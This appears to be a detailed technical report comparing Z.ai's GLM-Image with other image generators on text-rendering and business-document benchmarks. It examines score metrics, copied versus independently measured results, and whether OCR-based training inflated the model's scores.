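More posters are flawless when the errors cluster in a few of them. If 80% of posters were easy, with 98% of words correct, and the other 20% were hard, with 64% correct, the average would still be about 91%. About 82% of the easy posters and 1% of the hard ones would then be flawless, or roughly 66% overall. If all the errors fell in posters with no correct words, 91% would be flawless. Z.ai has not published the share of pictures without errors, although anyone with the generated pictures and the OCR readings could easily calculate it.

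Users can also try again, though someone has to proofread every attempt. At the independent rate of 40%, three attempts would produce at least one flawless poster 78% of the time, for less than five cents through Z.ai's API. Clustering makes retries less useful, because a prompt that is hard once is likely to be hard again.

### Longer passages

Geng and colleagues created LongText-Bench to test their own model, X-Omni, because existing tests asked for too little text. It has 160 prompts in each language. They cover eight settings:

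- signboards
- objects with labels
- printed materials
- web pages
- slides
- posters
- captions
- dialogues

GPT-4o wrote 20 prompts for each setting, half with shorter text and half with longer, and the researchers checked and adjusted them by hand. The shorter English texts mostly have 10 to 30 words and the longer ones 30 to 50. The shorter Chinese texts mostly have 20 to 40 characters and the longer ones usually more than 60. Tai and colleagues found that the average English prompt asks for 27 words, or 158 characters, which is more than a typical sign has but less than a page of a report.

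The model under test makes four pictures for each prompt, which reduces the effect of luck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, then reads the text in them. Geng and colleagues decided against edit distance because Qwen doesn't reliably return separate pieces of text in the right order, so a correct picture could get a low score. They use "text accuracy" instead, which is roughly the share of the requested text that appears anywhere in Qwen's output. A slide with its paragraphs in the wrong order can therefore still get full marks.

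*Boogu-Image-0.1* describes another limitation of LongText-Bench. The faster version of that model scores high on the test despite leaving visible flaws in dense layouts. Its developers trust the test to check whether the text is correct, but recommend that people also look at the images.

In English, GLM-Image scores lower than four of the models in Z.ai's table. The last column below shows the poster calculation for a 27-word notice.

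| Model | Text accuracy, English | Flawless 27-word notices, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.9890 | 74% |
| "Nano Banana 2.0" | 0.9808 | 59% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.9561 | 30% |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.9560 | 30% |
| GLM-Image | 0.9524 | 27% |

GLM-Image, GPT Image 1 and Qwen-Image-2512 score too close together to rank with 160 prompts. Seedream 4.5 is much more accurate, getting about 1% of the text wrong compared with almost 5% for GLM-Image. At those rates, Seedream 4.5 might produce an error-free notice on most attempts and GLM-Image on about one in four. As with the poster, both would produce error-free notices more often if the errors cluster.

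GLM-Image scores 0.952 on long English passages and 0.912 on short English text, but these scores don't show that long passages are easier for it, because the tests use different software to read the pictures and ask for different kinds of lettering. A vision-language model may also read a slightly damaged "CHOCOIATE" as "CHOCOLATE" and miss the error, because it has learned which words usually go together.

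"Nano Banana 2.0" scores 0.98 on long English passages but 0.78 on CVTG-2K, so the choice of test can matter a lot. A model that copies long notices almost perfectly is unlikely to misspell more than a fifth of the words on short signs. It may draw small, slanted or decorative lettering that people can read but OCR software can't. GLM-Image was trained with OCR rewards, so part of its 13-point lead over Google's model on CVTG-2K may come from lettering that software reads more easily rather than from better spelling. People would have to read the same pictures to find out.

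### Why Chinese is harder

GLM-Image scores 0.9788 on LongText-Bench in Chinese. Only Seedream 4.5 does better in Z.ai's table, with 0.9873. "Nano Banana 2.0" scores 0.949 and GPT Image 1 scores 0.619.

English uses 26 letters in upper and lower case, plus digits and punctuation. Everyday Chinese uses a few thousand characters, so the average character appears far less often in training data than the average letter. Many characters also fit ten or more strokes into the space of one or two letters, and the strokes blur together at small sizes. Small differences can change the meaning. The characters 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in the relative length of their two horizontal strokes.

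Models that can write English often can't write Chinese. In Geng and colleagues' tests, HiDream-I1, an open model from 2025, scored 0.543 in English and 0.024 in Chinese, while ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 scored 0.896 in English and 0.878 in Chinese. X-Omni needed extra Chinese data during reinforcement learning before it could write Chinese well.

GPT Image 1's Chinese score of 0.619 also comes from Geng and colleagues, who listed the model as GPT-4o in July 2025. It scored 0.956 in English, so it could clearly handle long passages. OpenAI hasn't explained the gap. The most likely reason is that the model's training included much less Chinese lettering than English. The model also did worse in Chinese on the text portion of OneIG-Bench, scoring 0.650 against 0.857 in English. OpenAI has since closed the gap with GPT Image 2, which *HiDream-O1-Image* lists at 0.960 in English and 0.961 in Chinese.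 GLM-Image's 36-point lead in Chinese was therefore over an older OpenAI model with a specific weakness, and its lead over GPT Image 2 is only about two points.

GLM-Image's own scores are higher in Chinese than in English, but the tests probably count characters in Chinese and words in English. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so characters are easier to count automatically. In English, one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If words have five letters and errors are independent, a word accuracy of 0.9524 means about 99% of letters are correct, which is higher than the 97.9% in Chinese.

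GLM-Image is 3.7 points behind Seedream 4.5 in English but only 0.9 points behind in Chinese, so it is relatively stronger in Chinese. Tai and colleagues found the same tendency when they ran it on their hardest prompts. It got 86% of whole phrases right in Chinese and 82% of words right in English, even though scoring by whole phrases is stricter.

The Chinese scores may be too high. *WeLM-Image* reports that open vision-language models are poor at noticing malformed characters, particularly Chinese ones, and describes a separate model trained to detect missing or extra strokes, blur and misalignment. LongText-Bench relies on an ordinary open vision-language model, which may recognize a character from its context and overlook a missing stroke. This would inflate every model's Chinese score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

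### Is it the best open-weight model for text?

In Z.ai's own table, the open-source Qwen-Image-2512 scores slightly higher than GLM-Image on long English passages. Z.ai nevertheless claims that GLM-Image ranks first among open-source models on both tests, and *Refining Words in Pictures* repeats the claim. For LongText-Bench, it can only be based on the Chinese half or on an average of both languages.

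GLM-Image leads the open-weight models in Z.ai's table on short text, but the table omits Emu3.5 and Ovis-Image. Emu3.5, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in October 2025, has a word accuracy of 0.9123 in Tai and colleagues' collection of published scores. That is 0.07 percentage points above GLM-Image, or about eleven words in the whole test, so the two are effectively tied. Emu3.5 also scores higher than GLM-Image on long English passages, at 0.976. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) had already reported in November that Ovis-Image had the highest word accuracy in the report's own CVTG-2K comparison.

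Several open-weight models now have higher published scores in English. The table combines figures from *HiDream-O1-Image*, *SenseNova-U1* (2026) and *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, the last of which collects results from many developers.

| Open-weight model | Date | CVTG-2K | LongText-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 | October 2025 | 0.912 | 0.976 |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | 0.912 | 0.952 |
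| HiDream-O1-Image | May 2026 | 0.913 | 0.979 |
| SenseNova-U1 | May 2026 | 0.940 | 0.979 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | by November 2026 | 0.948 | 0.988 |

SenseNova-U1.5 gets 5% of short words wrong, compared with GLM-Image's 9%, and at 8 billion parameters it is half the size. Tai and colleagues' retrained Qwen-Image also reaches 0.940. GLM-Image was therefore level with the best open-weight model on short English text when it came out, but it was never the best on long English text, and by May 2026 it had fallen behind on both.

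Its Chinese score has held up much better. HiDream-O1-Image scores 0.978 on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench, almost exactly the same as GLM-Image, and HiDream's much larger closed version scores 0.980. But scores this close to the maximum are weak evidence of which model is better. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues found GLM-Image and GPT Image 2 only 0.004 apart on this half of the test, but 0.18 apart on their own, harder Chinese test.

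Those researchers also asked people to rate pictures from eight or nine models and compared the resulting ranking with the models' rankings on existing text-rendering tests. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.54 to 0.73. CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but a lead of a point or two on either is a poor predictor of which model people would prefer.

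## Do outside tests of text rendering agree?

Outside tests mostly confirm that GLM-Image copies short text very well. On the main one, WeGenBench, it came second only to Seedream 4.5 on four of five text measures. Its results are weaker for longer text. Tencent apparently reran Z.ai's two tests and got lower scores for GLM-Image than Z.ai had reported. On a harder test, GLM-Image finished well behind GPT Image 2.

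### How WeGenBench scores text

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-Image and its rivals on 2,000 prompts for images containing text, half in English and half in Chinese. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, whose own model is in the comparison, so they had no obvious reason to favour Z.ai's. They ran the open models at their recommended default settings.

The requested text is short, about 22 characters per picture in either language. In English that is 3.6 words, compared with 8.1 on CVTG-2K. But the settings are more varied, including app screens, certificates, science diagrams and artistic lettering.

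Two programs read each picture. One is ordinary OCR software, and the other is TextPecker, a vision-language model trained to detect malformed characters. The first two measures below use OCR, and the other three use TextPecker. Suppose a prompt asks for a bakery window with the words "BREAD" and "OPEN", and the picture shows "BREAD", "OPFN" and an unrequested "MILK".

- **Edit similarity** compares all the requested text with all the text in the picture, after joining the pieces in the order that fits best. Turning BREADOPEN into BREADOPFNMILK takes one replacement and four insertions, and the longer string has 13 characters, so the score is 1 − 5/13, or 0.62.
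- **Sentence accuracy** is the share of requested pieces of text that are exactly right. Here it is one of two, or 0.50.
- **The quality score** is the share of characters in the picture that are well formed, whatever they spell. All 13 are clear letters, so the score is 1.
- **GNED** (generalized normalized edit distance) pairs up individual characters and counts the mismatches and leftovers, with less regard for their order. It also comes to 0.62 here.
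- **Character F1** combines precision, the share of characters in the picture that the prompt requested (8/13), with recall, the share of requested characters that the picture contains (8/9). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73.

The test covered 18 configurations, because some models took part both with and without a reasoning or prompt-rewriting step.

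| Measure | Bakery example | GLM-Image | GLM-Image's rank | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.62 | 0.73 | 2nd | 0.74 |
| Sentence accuracy | 0.50 | 0.56 | joint 3rd | 0.59 |
| Quality score | 1.00 | 0.92 | 2nd | 0.93 |
| GNED | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2nd | 0.76 |
| Character F1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 2nd | 0.79 |

Seedream 4.5 leads on all five measures, whereas GLM-Image was slightly ahead of it on CVTG-2K. The gaps are small on both tests, so the two models are probably about equally good at short text. Among the open-weight models, GLM-Image came first on four measures and tied for first on sentence accuracy.

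GLM-Image's sentence accuracy of 0.56 on WeGenBench is lower than its 91% word accuracy on CVTG-2K would suggest. The average piece of English text in WeGenBench has about 2.8 words, so at 91% per word, roughly 77% of the pieces should be entirely correct. Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring. Liang and colleagues warn that a correct phrase can count as an error if the OCR software splits it differently from the prompt. Even the best model reached only 0.59, so the measure is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often the text in an image will be correct.

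### Where it does well and badly

Liang and colleagues do not break down GLM-Image's scores by language or text length. They report only that most models did slightly better in Chinese, probably because the Chinese texts tend to be shorter and more conventionally laid out.

GLM-Image scores nearly the same on four kinds of difficult text, measured by the average of character F1 and edit similarity: 0.81 for handwriting, 0.80 for artistic lettering, 0.80 for mixed Chinese and English, and 0.79 for complex layouts. Qwen-Image-2512 scores between 0.68 and 0.70 on these, and FLUX.2-dev between 0.53 and 0.65. When prompted for a handwritten Chinese letter of commendation on a clipboard, GLM-Image and Seedream 4.5 reproduced it accurately, while FLUX.2-dev added illegible scribbles.

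No model scored a character F1 above 0.55 on English app screens. The researchers attribute the low scores to small, densely packed type, so slides or diagrams with many small labels may have the same problem.

GLM-Image was also weak outside text rendering. On 2,000 general prompts, a judge model checked the pictures against lists of yes-or-no questions, and GLM-Image scored 0.86, the lowest of the 18 configurations. When a prompt called for a sneaker made of concrete beside one made of neon-orange yarn, it mixed up the two materials. The same kind of error might well put a correctly spelled label on the wrong part of a diagram.

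### Why GPT Image 2 scores so low

GLM-Image scores 22 points higher than GPT Image 2 on character F1 and 29 points higher than Google's Nano Banana 2. These margins are misleading because most of the difference comes from text that the prompts didn't request.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Character F1 | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| GLM-Image | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
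| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Z-Image | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

GPT Image 2 is only 3 points behind GLM-Image on recall but 23 points behind on precision. Liang and colleagues explain that closed services often rewrite prompts automatically, which may add text. When the requested text is this short, one extra phrase lowers precision sharply. If the prompt asks for 22 characters and the picture contains those plus 22 more, precision falls to 0.5 even though the spelling is perfect.

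Results for Baidu's ERNIE-Image-Turbo, which was tested with and without prompt rewriting, support this explanation. Rewriting lowered its character F1 from 0.75 to 0.65 but left its sentence accuracy at 0.56. Sentence accuracy ignores extra text, so it is the fairest of the five measures for comparing GLM-Image with closed models. GPT Image 2, GLM-Image and Nano Banana 2 score within two points of one another on this measure.

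Someone who asks for a café menu may welcome a few invented dishes, but a designer working with approved wording will not. If users have GLM-4.7 rewrite their prompts, as Z.ai advises, GLM-Image may add more text, which would lower its precision.

### Which published scores are new?

Many papers list scores for GLM-Image, but most of the figures for CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench originally come from Z.ai, so they are not evidence that other researchers have reproduced its results.

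Wen and colleagues, who built a faster version of GLM-Image, list scores for the original (the "teacher") and for the original Qwen-Image, but both rows are almost certainly copied rather than measured independently. The GLM-Image scores match Z.ai's figures exactly, with word accuracy of 0.9116, edit similarity of 0.9557 and 0.8975 for pictures with five text regions. The Qwen-Image row is also identical to the one in *HiDream-O1-Image*.

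| Source | Test | GLM-Image's score | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | CVTG-2K | 0.9116 | Copied |
| *Boogu-Image-0.1* | LongText-Bench | 0.952 English, 0.979 Chinese | Copied, as stated there |
| Zhaoqianqian and colleagues | CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench | 0.9116; 0.952 and 0.979 | Copied, as stated there |
| Zhaoqianqian and colleagues | TextCanvasBench | 0.718 English, 0.729 Chinese | New |
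| Liang and colleagues | WeGenBench | 0.78 (character F1) | New |
| Tai and colleagues | Their hardest prompts | 82% of English words, 86% of Chinese phrases | New |
| *WeLM-Image* | CVTG-2K | 0.886 | Probably new |
| *WeLM-Image* | LongText-Bench | 0.912 English, 0.972 Chinese | Probably new |

*LLaDA-Image* leaves GLM-Image out of both text tables, so it doesn't show how well the model renders text. It includes GLM-Image only in a comparison of general picture quality, using a test introduced in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026). That test's developers generated their own pictures with GLM-Image, but the test doesn't measure spelling.

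The WeGenBench results have been copied too. *WeLM-Image* repeats GLM-Image's five text scores unchanged. It also lists Nano Banana 2's text scores under the name "Nano-Banana-Pro", which adds to the confusion over Google's model names.

### Lower scores in Tencent's rerun

*WeLM-Image* provides the closest thing to an independent check of Z.ai's own results. Its scores for GLM-Image differ from Z.ai's on several tests, so Tencent very probably ran the model itself. On CVTG-2K, GLM-Image gets 11% of words wrong in Tencent's results, compared with 9% in Z.ai's. On the English half of LongText-Bench, it gets almost 9% of the text wrong, compared with 5% in Z.ai's results. The Chinese scores are nearly the same.

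Other models also score differently in Tencent's hands. This table gives the average of the English and Chinese scores on LongText-Bench.

| Model | Previously published | In *WeLM-Image* |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| GLM-Image | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.945 | 0.934 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.922 | 0.928 |

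GLM-Image loses the most, 2.4 points, and drops from second to fourth. It also falls behind Qwen-Image-2512, which was already available when Z.ai claimed first place among open-source models on this test. If Tencent's figures are right, that claim is wrong even for the average of the two languages.

Qwen-Image-2512 has a word accuracy of 0.8604 on CVTG-2K in Z.ai's table but 0.838 in *LLaDA-Image*, a gap of 2.2 points. GLM-Image's gap on the same test is similar, at 2.6 points, so it does not show that Z.ai did anything wrong. A lead of one or two points between scores from different tables is very little evidence that one model is better.

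### Longer text

The tests so far use little text. Even in LongText-Bench, the text to be rendered averages only 120 characters, according to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). The report describes the test as nearly saturated because the strong models it compares all score between 96 and 99 out of 100.

TextCanvasBench, from Zhaoqianqian and colleagues, covers longer and more complex text, and GLM-Image does much worse on it. In Chinese, it scores 0.729, compared with 0.913 for GPT Image 2. Z-Image-Turbo also scores higher than GLM-Image in both languages, although GLM-Image beats Z-Image-Turbo on WeGenBench and both halves of LongText-Bench. The test also checks whether words belong to the right things, so spelling may not be the main problem. In English, GLM-Image's scores on the test's four parts range from 51 to 93 out of 100.

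*UltraText Bench* (2026) is an even denser test, averaging 944 characters per picture across about seven text regions. It does not include GLM-Image, but its results show that a model's score on short text can be a poor guide to how well it renders dense text. HiDream-O1-Image is slightly ahead of GPT Image 2 on CVTG-2K, with 0.913 against 0.900, but on the dense test a judge model gave it 46 points out of 100 and GPT Image 2 99. Qwen-Image-2512's English score fell from 87 to 43 as the average text grew from about 490 to 2,390 characters. GLM-Image could do better on dense text than these open models, but its 91% on CVTG-2K is not evidence that it would.

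### Did GLM-Image learn to please OCR software?

Z.ai's training rewards and CVTG-2K both rely on OCR, so GLM-Image may have learned to make text easy for such software to read, as well as to spell correctly. It could favour plain, upright lettering even when a prompt asks for cursive. It could also leave out strokes that the software doesn't need to read the text.

Users want text that reads correctly, and the reward measures this. Misspelling a word normally lowers the reward, so a model has to learn to spell to score well. The reward measures style and the exact shape of each character less well, so a model trained on it could still do poorly on both.

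WeGenBench offers some evidence on character shapes because it scores text with both OCR and TextPecker, which checks for malformed characters and first appeared in February 2026, after GLM-Image's release. If GLM-Image's characters were malformed but still readable by OCR software, its score should drop sharply with TextPecker. Its character F1 is 0.79 with OCR and 0.78 with TextPecker, while Qwen-Image-2512's drops from 0.68 to 0.59.

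This makes crude exploitation of OCR unlikely, at least for short text. But TextPecker is a model too and misses some errors, and Liang and colleagues checked their measures of prompt-following and beauty against human judgments but didn't check their text measures. The question of style also remains open, because GLM-Image's score of 0.81 for handwriting shows that the words were mostly right but doesn't measure whether they looked handwritten.

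GLM-Image and GPT Image 2 are almost tied on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench but far apart on TextCanvasBench. This difference may not support the objection, because TextCanvasBench's tasks are also harder. GLM-Image could simply be worse at long or complicated text, which would be a real limit on its skill but would not mean that the short-text scores are inflated.

Human readers could settle the matter by typing out the text they see in the CVTG-2K pictures, without knowing the prompts, and separately judging whether the lettering has the requested style. The most useful comparison is with Google's "Nano Banana 2.0", which trails GLM-Image by 13 points in OCR scoring. If people find the same gap, GLM-Image does spell short text better. If Google's model closes the gap because people can read lettering that the software can't, the OCR score understated its spelling accuracy. And if GLM-Image's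 own accuracy drops well below 91%, or its cursive turns out to be ordinary print, then it has partly learned to produce lettering that is easy for OCR software to read.

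## How does it do on slides, charts, posters and scientific figures?

GLM-Image does badly on these documents in BizGenEval, a test from March 2026, although Z.ai promotes it for this kind of work. It scores 4.4 out of 100 on the easy questions about text, compared with 45.0 for Z-Image and 39.2 for Qwen-Image-2512, even though it beats both models on CVTG-2K. GLM-Image also shows weaknesses in two later tests, but the gaps are much smaller. These tests suggest that it has more trouble putting text in the right place than drawing the letters.

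### What BizGenEval asks for

*BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, tested 26 image generators on 400 prompts. The prompts cover five types of document (slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures) and four abilities (text, layout, attributes and knowledge). Attributes include colours, shapes, icons and the number of objects. Each combination of document type and ability has 20 prompts, so there are 100 prompts per ability and 80 per document type.

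The prompts for text, layout and attributes describe real designs. The team collected 1,819 images from professional sources, kept 300 and turned each into a prompt of roughly 200 to 1,400 tokens. One text prompt describes an infographic with the title "6 REASONS TO GET UP EARLY" on three lines, followed by panels that each have a heading and paragraph in a specified position. One attribute prompt specifies a row of exactly seven pink squares with a different icon in each.

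The prompts that test knowledge are shorter, at 100 to 200 tokens, because they leave out the key facts. One asks for a slide about elephant toothpaste, a classroom experiment in which hydrogen peroxide breaks down so fast that it erupts in foam. The slide needs a balanced chemical equation and a table of catalysts with plausible reaction rates. The model has to supply the equation (2 H₂O₂ → 2 H₂O + O₂) and show that manganese dioxide speeds up the reaction more than yeast does. Li and colleagues leave that comparison out of the prompt and use it for grading, so a slide that lists yeast as the faster catalyst is wrong even if its table is neat.

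### How the scoring works

Every prompt comes with 20 yes-or-no questions, ten easy and ten hard. The easy ones mostly cover basic layout, prominent features and the main text, and the hard ones cover fine detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash looks at the finished picture and answers all 20 at once. The easy and hard questions then get separate scores:

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of wrong answers)

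A poster that passes eight of its ten easy questions loses 0.2 for each of the two errors and scores 0.6, or 60 out of 100. With six right it scores 20, and with five or fewer right it scores 0, so a model that got half the questions right on every picture would score 0 overall.

Li and colleagues chose this rule to spread out the models' scores, and it does, but it also makes low scores hard to interpret. With a score of *s* out of 100, the share of right answers could be anywhere from *s*% to (50 + *s*/2)%. It is lowest when the answers for each picture are either all right or all wrong, and highest when at least half the answers are right for every picture.

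### Scores by ability

The table gives the hard score first and the easy score second.

| Model | Text | Knowledge | Layout | Attributes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 86.4 / 95.0 | 82.6 / 96.2 | 72.2 / 91.2 | 65.6 / 92.2 | 76.7 / 93.7 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 41.4 / 72.4 | 21.4 / 58.2 | 35.4 / 71.6 | 22.4 / 62.8 | 30.1 / 66.2 |
| Emu3.5 | 7.0 / 33.6 | 1.2 / 11.0 | 30.4 / 63.4 | 14.2 / 52.6 | 13.2 / 40.2 |
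| Z-Image | 2.8 / 45.0 | 0.6 / 13.2 | 26.8 / 69.2 | 2.6 / 47.6 | 8.2 / 43.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1.8 / 39.2 | 0.0 / 6.4 | 22.2 / 70.6 | 1.2 / 47.8 | 6.3 / 41.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.6 / 17.6 | 0.0 / 4.4 | 10.4 / 51.2 | 0.2 / 22.2 | 2.8 / 23.8 |
| GLM-Image | 0.2 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 5.4 / 43.2 | 0.0 / 13.4 | 1.4 / 15.3 |

GLM-Image ranks 18th of the 26 models. Seedream 4.5 and Emu3.5, its closest rivals on CVTG-2K, both do far better here, so skill with short text doesn't guarantee skill with business documents.

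GLM-Image scored 0.2 on the hard text questions, which means that exactly one of its 100 pictures had six correct answers. In the other 99, at least half the answers were wrong. On the easy text questions, at most 22 pictures could have scored above zero.

Much of the text could still be correct. GLM-Image's easy score of 4.4 is compatible with 4% to 52% of answers being right, and Z-Image's 45.0 with 45% to 72%. If every question in a test were an independent trial, the scores would correspond to about 39% right for GLM-Image, 55% for Qwen-Image, 69% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 72% for Z-Image. Z-Image would then get just under twice as many answers right as GLM-Image, although its score is about ten times as high.

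GLM-Image's knowledge score is a poor measure of what the model has learned. If the equation on the elephant-toothpaste slide is illegible, the slide fails whether or not the model has learned the right equation. Lack of knowledge is also a separate obstacle for other open-weight models. Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512 score around 40 on easy text questions but only 13.2 and 6.4 on easy knowledge questions.

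### Posters against charts

Document type matters even more for GLM-Image than it does for its rivals.

| Document | GLM-Image | Z-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posters | 3.8 / 24.8 | 12.0 / 50.0 | 11.5 / 47.0 | 76.5 / 94.8 |
| Web pages | 1.8 / 27.3 | 6.2 / 48.5 | 7.2 / 48.0 | 77.5 / 96.5 |
| Slides | 1.5 / 22.8 | 12.2 / 43.8 | 10.2 / 45.0 | 82.2 / 94.8 |
| Scientific figures | 0.0 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 37.0 | 74.2 / 90.0 |
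| Charts | 0.0 / 0.5 | 8.8 / 30.5 | 2.2 / 28.0 | 73.0 / 92.2 |

GLM-Image's easy score is about half of Z-Image's on posters and close to zero on charts. At least 78 of its 80 charts failed half or more of the easy questions.

Charts are hard to generate because the position of each mark carries information. One prompt specifies a group of markers with the values 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12. Nano Banana Pro plotted and labelled all five correctly, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 labelled every marker "12", and Qwen-Image-2512 left the numbers out.

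The averages imply that GLM-Image averages about 70 on easy layout questions for slides, web pages and posters. Its easy layout score over all five document types is 43.2, and charts and scientific figures add almost nothing to it. Each type's score is the average over four abilities, so charts, which score 0.5, can have at most 2 points for easy layout questions, and scientific figures, which score 1.5, at most 6. Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512 also score about 70 on easy layout questions, but over all five types.

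GLM-Image can therefore arrange a slide or poster quite well. Its layouts probably fail on scientific figures partly because the questions identify objects by their labels. For example, one question is whether four dashed regions labeled "backbone", "encoder", "decoder" and "prediction heads" stand in a row. If the labels are unreadable, the answer is no, even when all four regions are in the right place.

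### Can the judge be trusted?

Li and colleagues checked Gemini's answers against those of 59 people with experience in visual design or reading data. They drew 2,000 questions at random, gave each person ten of them plus two simple control questions, and threw out nine responses that failed the controls. People and judge agreed on 90.9% of answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.77:

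κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 60% agreement, and that the judge avoided roughly three quarters of the disagreements expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse as a judge, with 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.62. Gemini's scores for GPT Image 1.5 also barely changed when the team repeated the marking three times.

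The check covered two open-weight models (Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512) and three closed ones (Seedream 5.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro), but not GLM-Image. Gemini could be less reliable on GLM-Image's pictures, for example if it can't read crowded charts that a patient person could. But under the independence assumption, Gemini would have to have wrongly failed about a third of GLM-Image's answers to explain the whole gap to Z-Image on easy text questions, far more than its 9% disagreement with people on the other models.

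### What other tests of documents show

TextCanvasBench is the most useful comparison because it scores letter shapes, wording, layout and meaning separately. Its 1,600 prompts cover infographics, slides, posters and app screens, among other formats, with an average of 27 pieces of text and 634 characters per picture. The scores below are out of 100 and are for English prompts.

| Model | Letter shapes | Wording | Layout and style | Meaning |
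|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 97.7 | 70.8 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 95.5 | 66.1 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| GLM-Image | 93.2 | 51.2 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | 89.4 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.2 | 39.5 | 90.2 | 61.3 |

GLM-Image draws the best-formed letters of the six open-weight models in this test. Its wording is nearly as accurate as Z-Image-Turbo's and much more accurate than Qwen-Image's. But it trails Z-Image-Turbo by 12 points on layout and style (the position, order, size, direction, colour and font of the text) and by 20 points on meaning, which includes whether each value is next to the right label.

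GLM-Image beats Qwen-Image by 12 points on wording in TextCanvasBench, but on BizGenEval's easy text questions it scores only 4.4 to Qwen-Image's 17.6. A general inability to write dense text therefore seems unlikely to explain its low BizGenEval score.

In *ChartGalaxy++*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-Image and ten other models on infographic charts, which combine data with pictures and text. Each prompt contained a scene graph, a structured list of every element in the chart with its position, content and group. Charts in the full collection average 72 elements. Software then extracted a scene graph from each generated picture and compared it with the original.

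| Model | Elements overall | Text | Position | Grouping | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 69.3 | 86.2 | 43.1 | 75.4 | 64.2 |
| Ideogram 4 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 47.4 | 58.5 | 49.2 |
| SenseNova-U1 Infographic | 48.5 | 60.7 | 30.9 | 40.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 40.1 | 15.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 19.1 |
| GLM-Image | 35.9 | 19.1 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 18.7 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 16.6 | 6.6 |

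On *ChartGalaxy++*, GLM-Image has the lowest position score of the eleven models. Its text score is also very low, but slightly above that of Qwen-Image-2512. It does not fall far behind Qwen-Image-2512 as it did on BizGenEval's charts, where GLM-Image scored 0.5 and Qwen-Image-2512 scored 28.0. *ChartGalaxy++* gives partial credit, which narrows such gaps. It also uses scene graphs as prompts, which are an unusual input for a model designed for ordinary prose. Ideogram 4 had an advantage here because its developers trained it on structured descriptions with positions.

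The only comparison on scientific illustrations is informal. *S1-Omni-Image* (2026), which introduces a rival model, describes some of GLM-Image's results as dense posters with cluttered organization and a weak visual hierarchy. This is consistent with the layout scores, but it is based on selected examples.

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models but not GLM-Image, which was released the same month. Its results are still a useful guide to how hard infographics are when the prompt supplies all the data. Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of the yes-or-no questions, but only 49% of its infographics passed every question. Seedream 4.5, which is about as good as GLM-Image at short text, passed 61% of the questions. The open-weight models, including Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, all passed fewer than 48%. The most common failure was missing data, so a chart can look finished but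 lack some of the requested figures.

Training on slides can help a model a great deal. *InfoVis* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on more than 13 million slide records, then on another 1.9 million of higher quality. On BizGenEval's slides, the resulting model scored 46.0 on hard questions and 79.8 on easy ones. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 leads that comparison with 84.0 and 95.0. GLM-Image scored 1.5 and 22.8 despite having 16 billion parameters, so its size is not what holds it back on slides. It may have been trained on too few of them, but Z.ai has not disclosed its training data.

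### Why does a leader on CVTG-2K trail here?

Several factors affect every model. They help explain why BizGenEval scores are so low, but they can explain why GLM-Image trails its rivals only if they affect it more.

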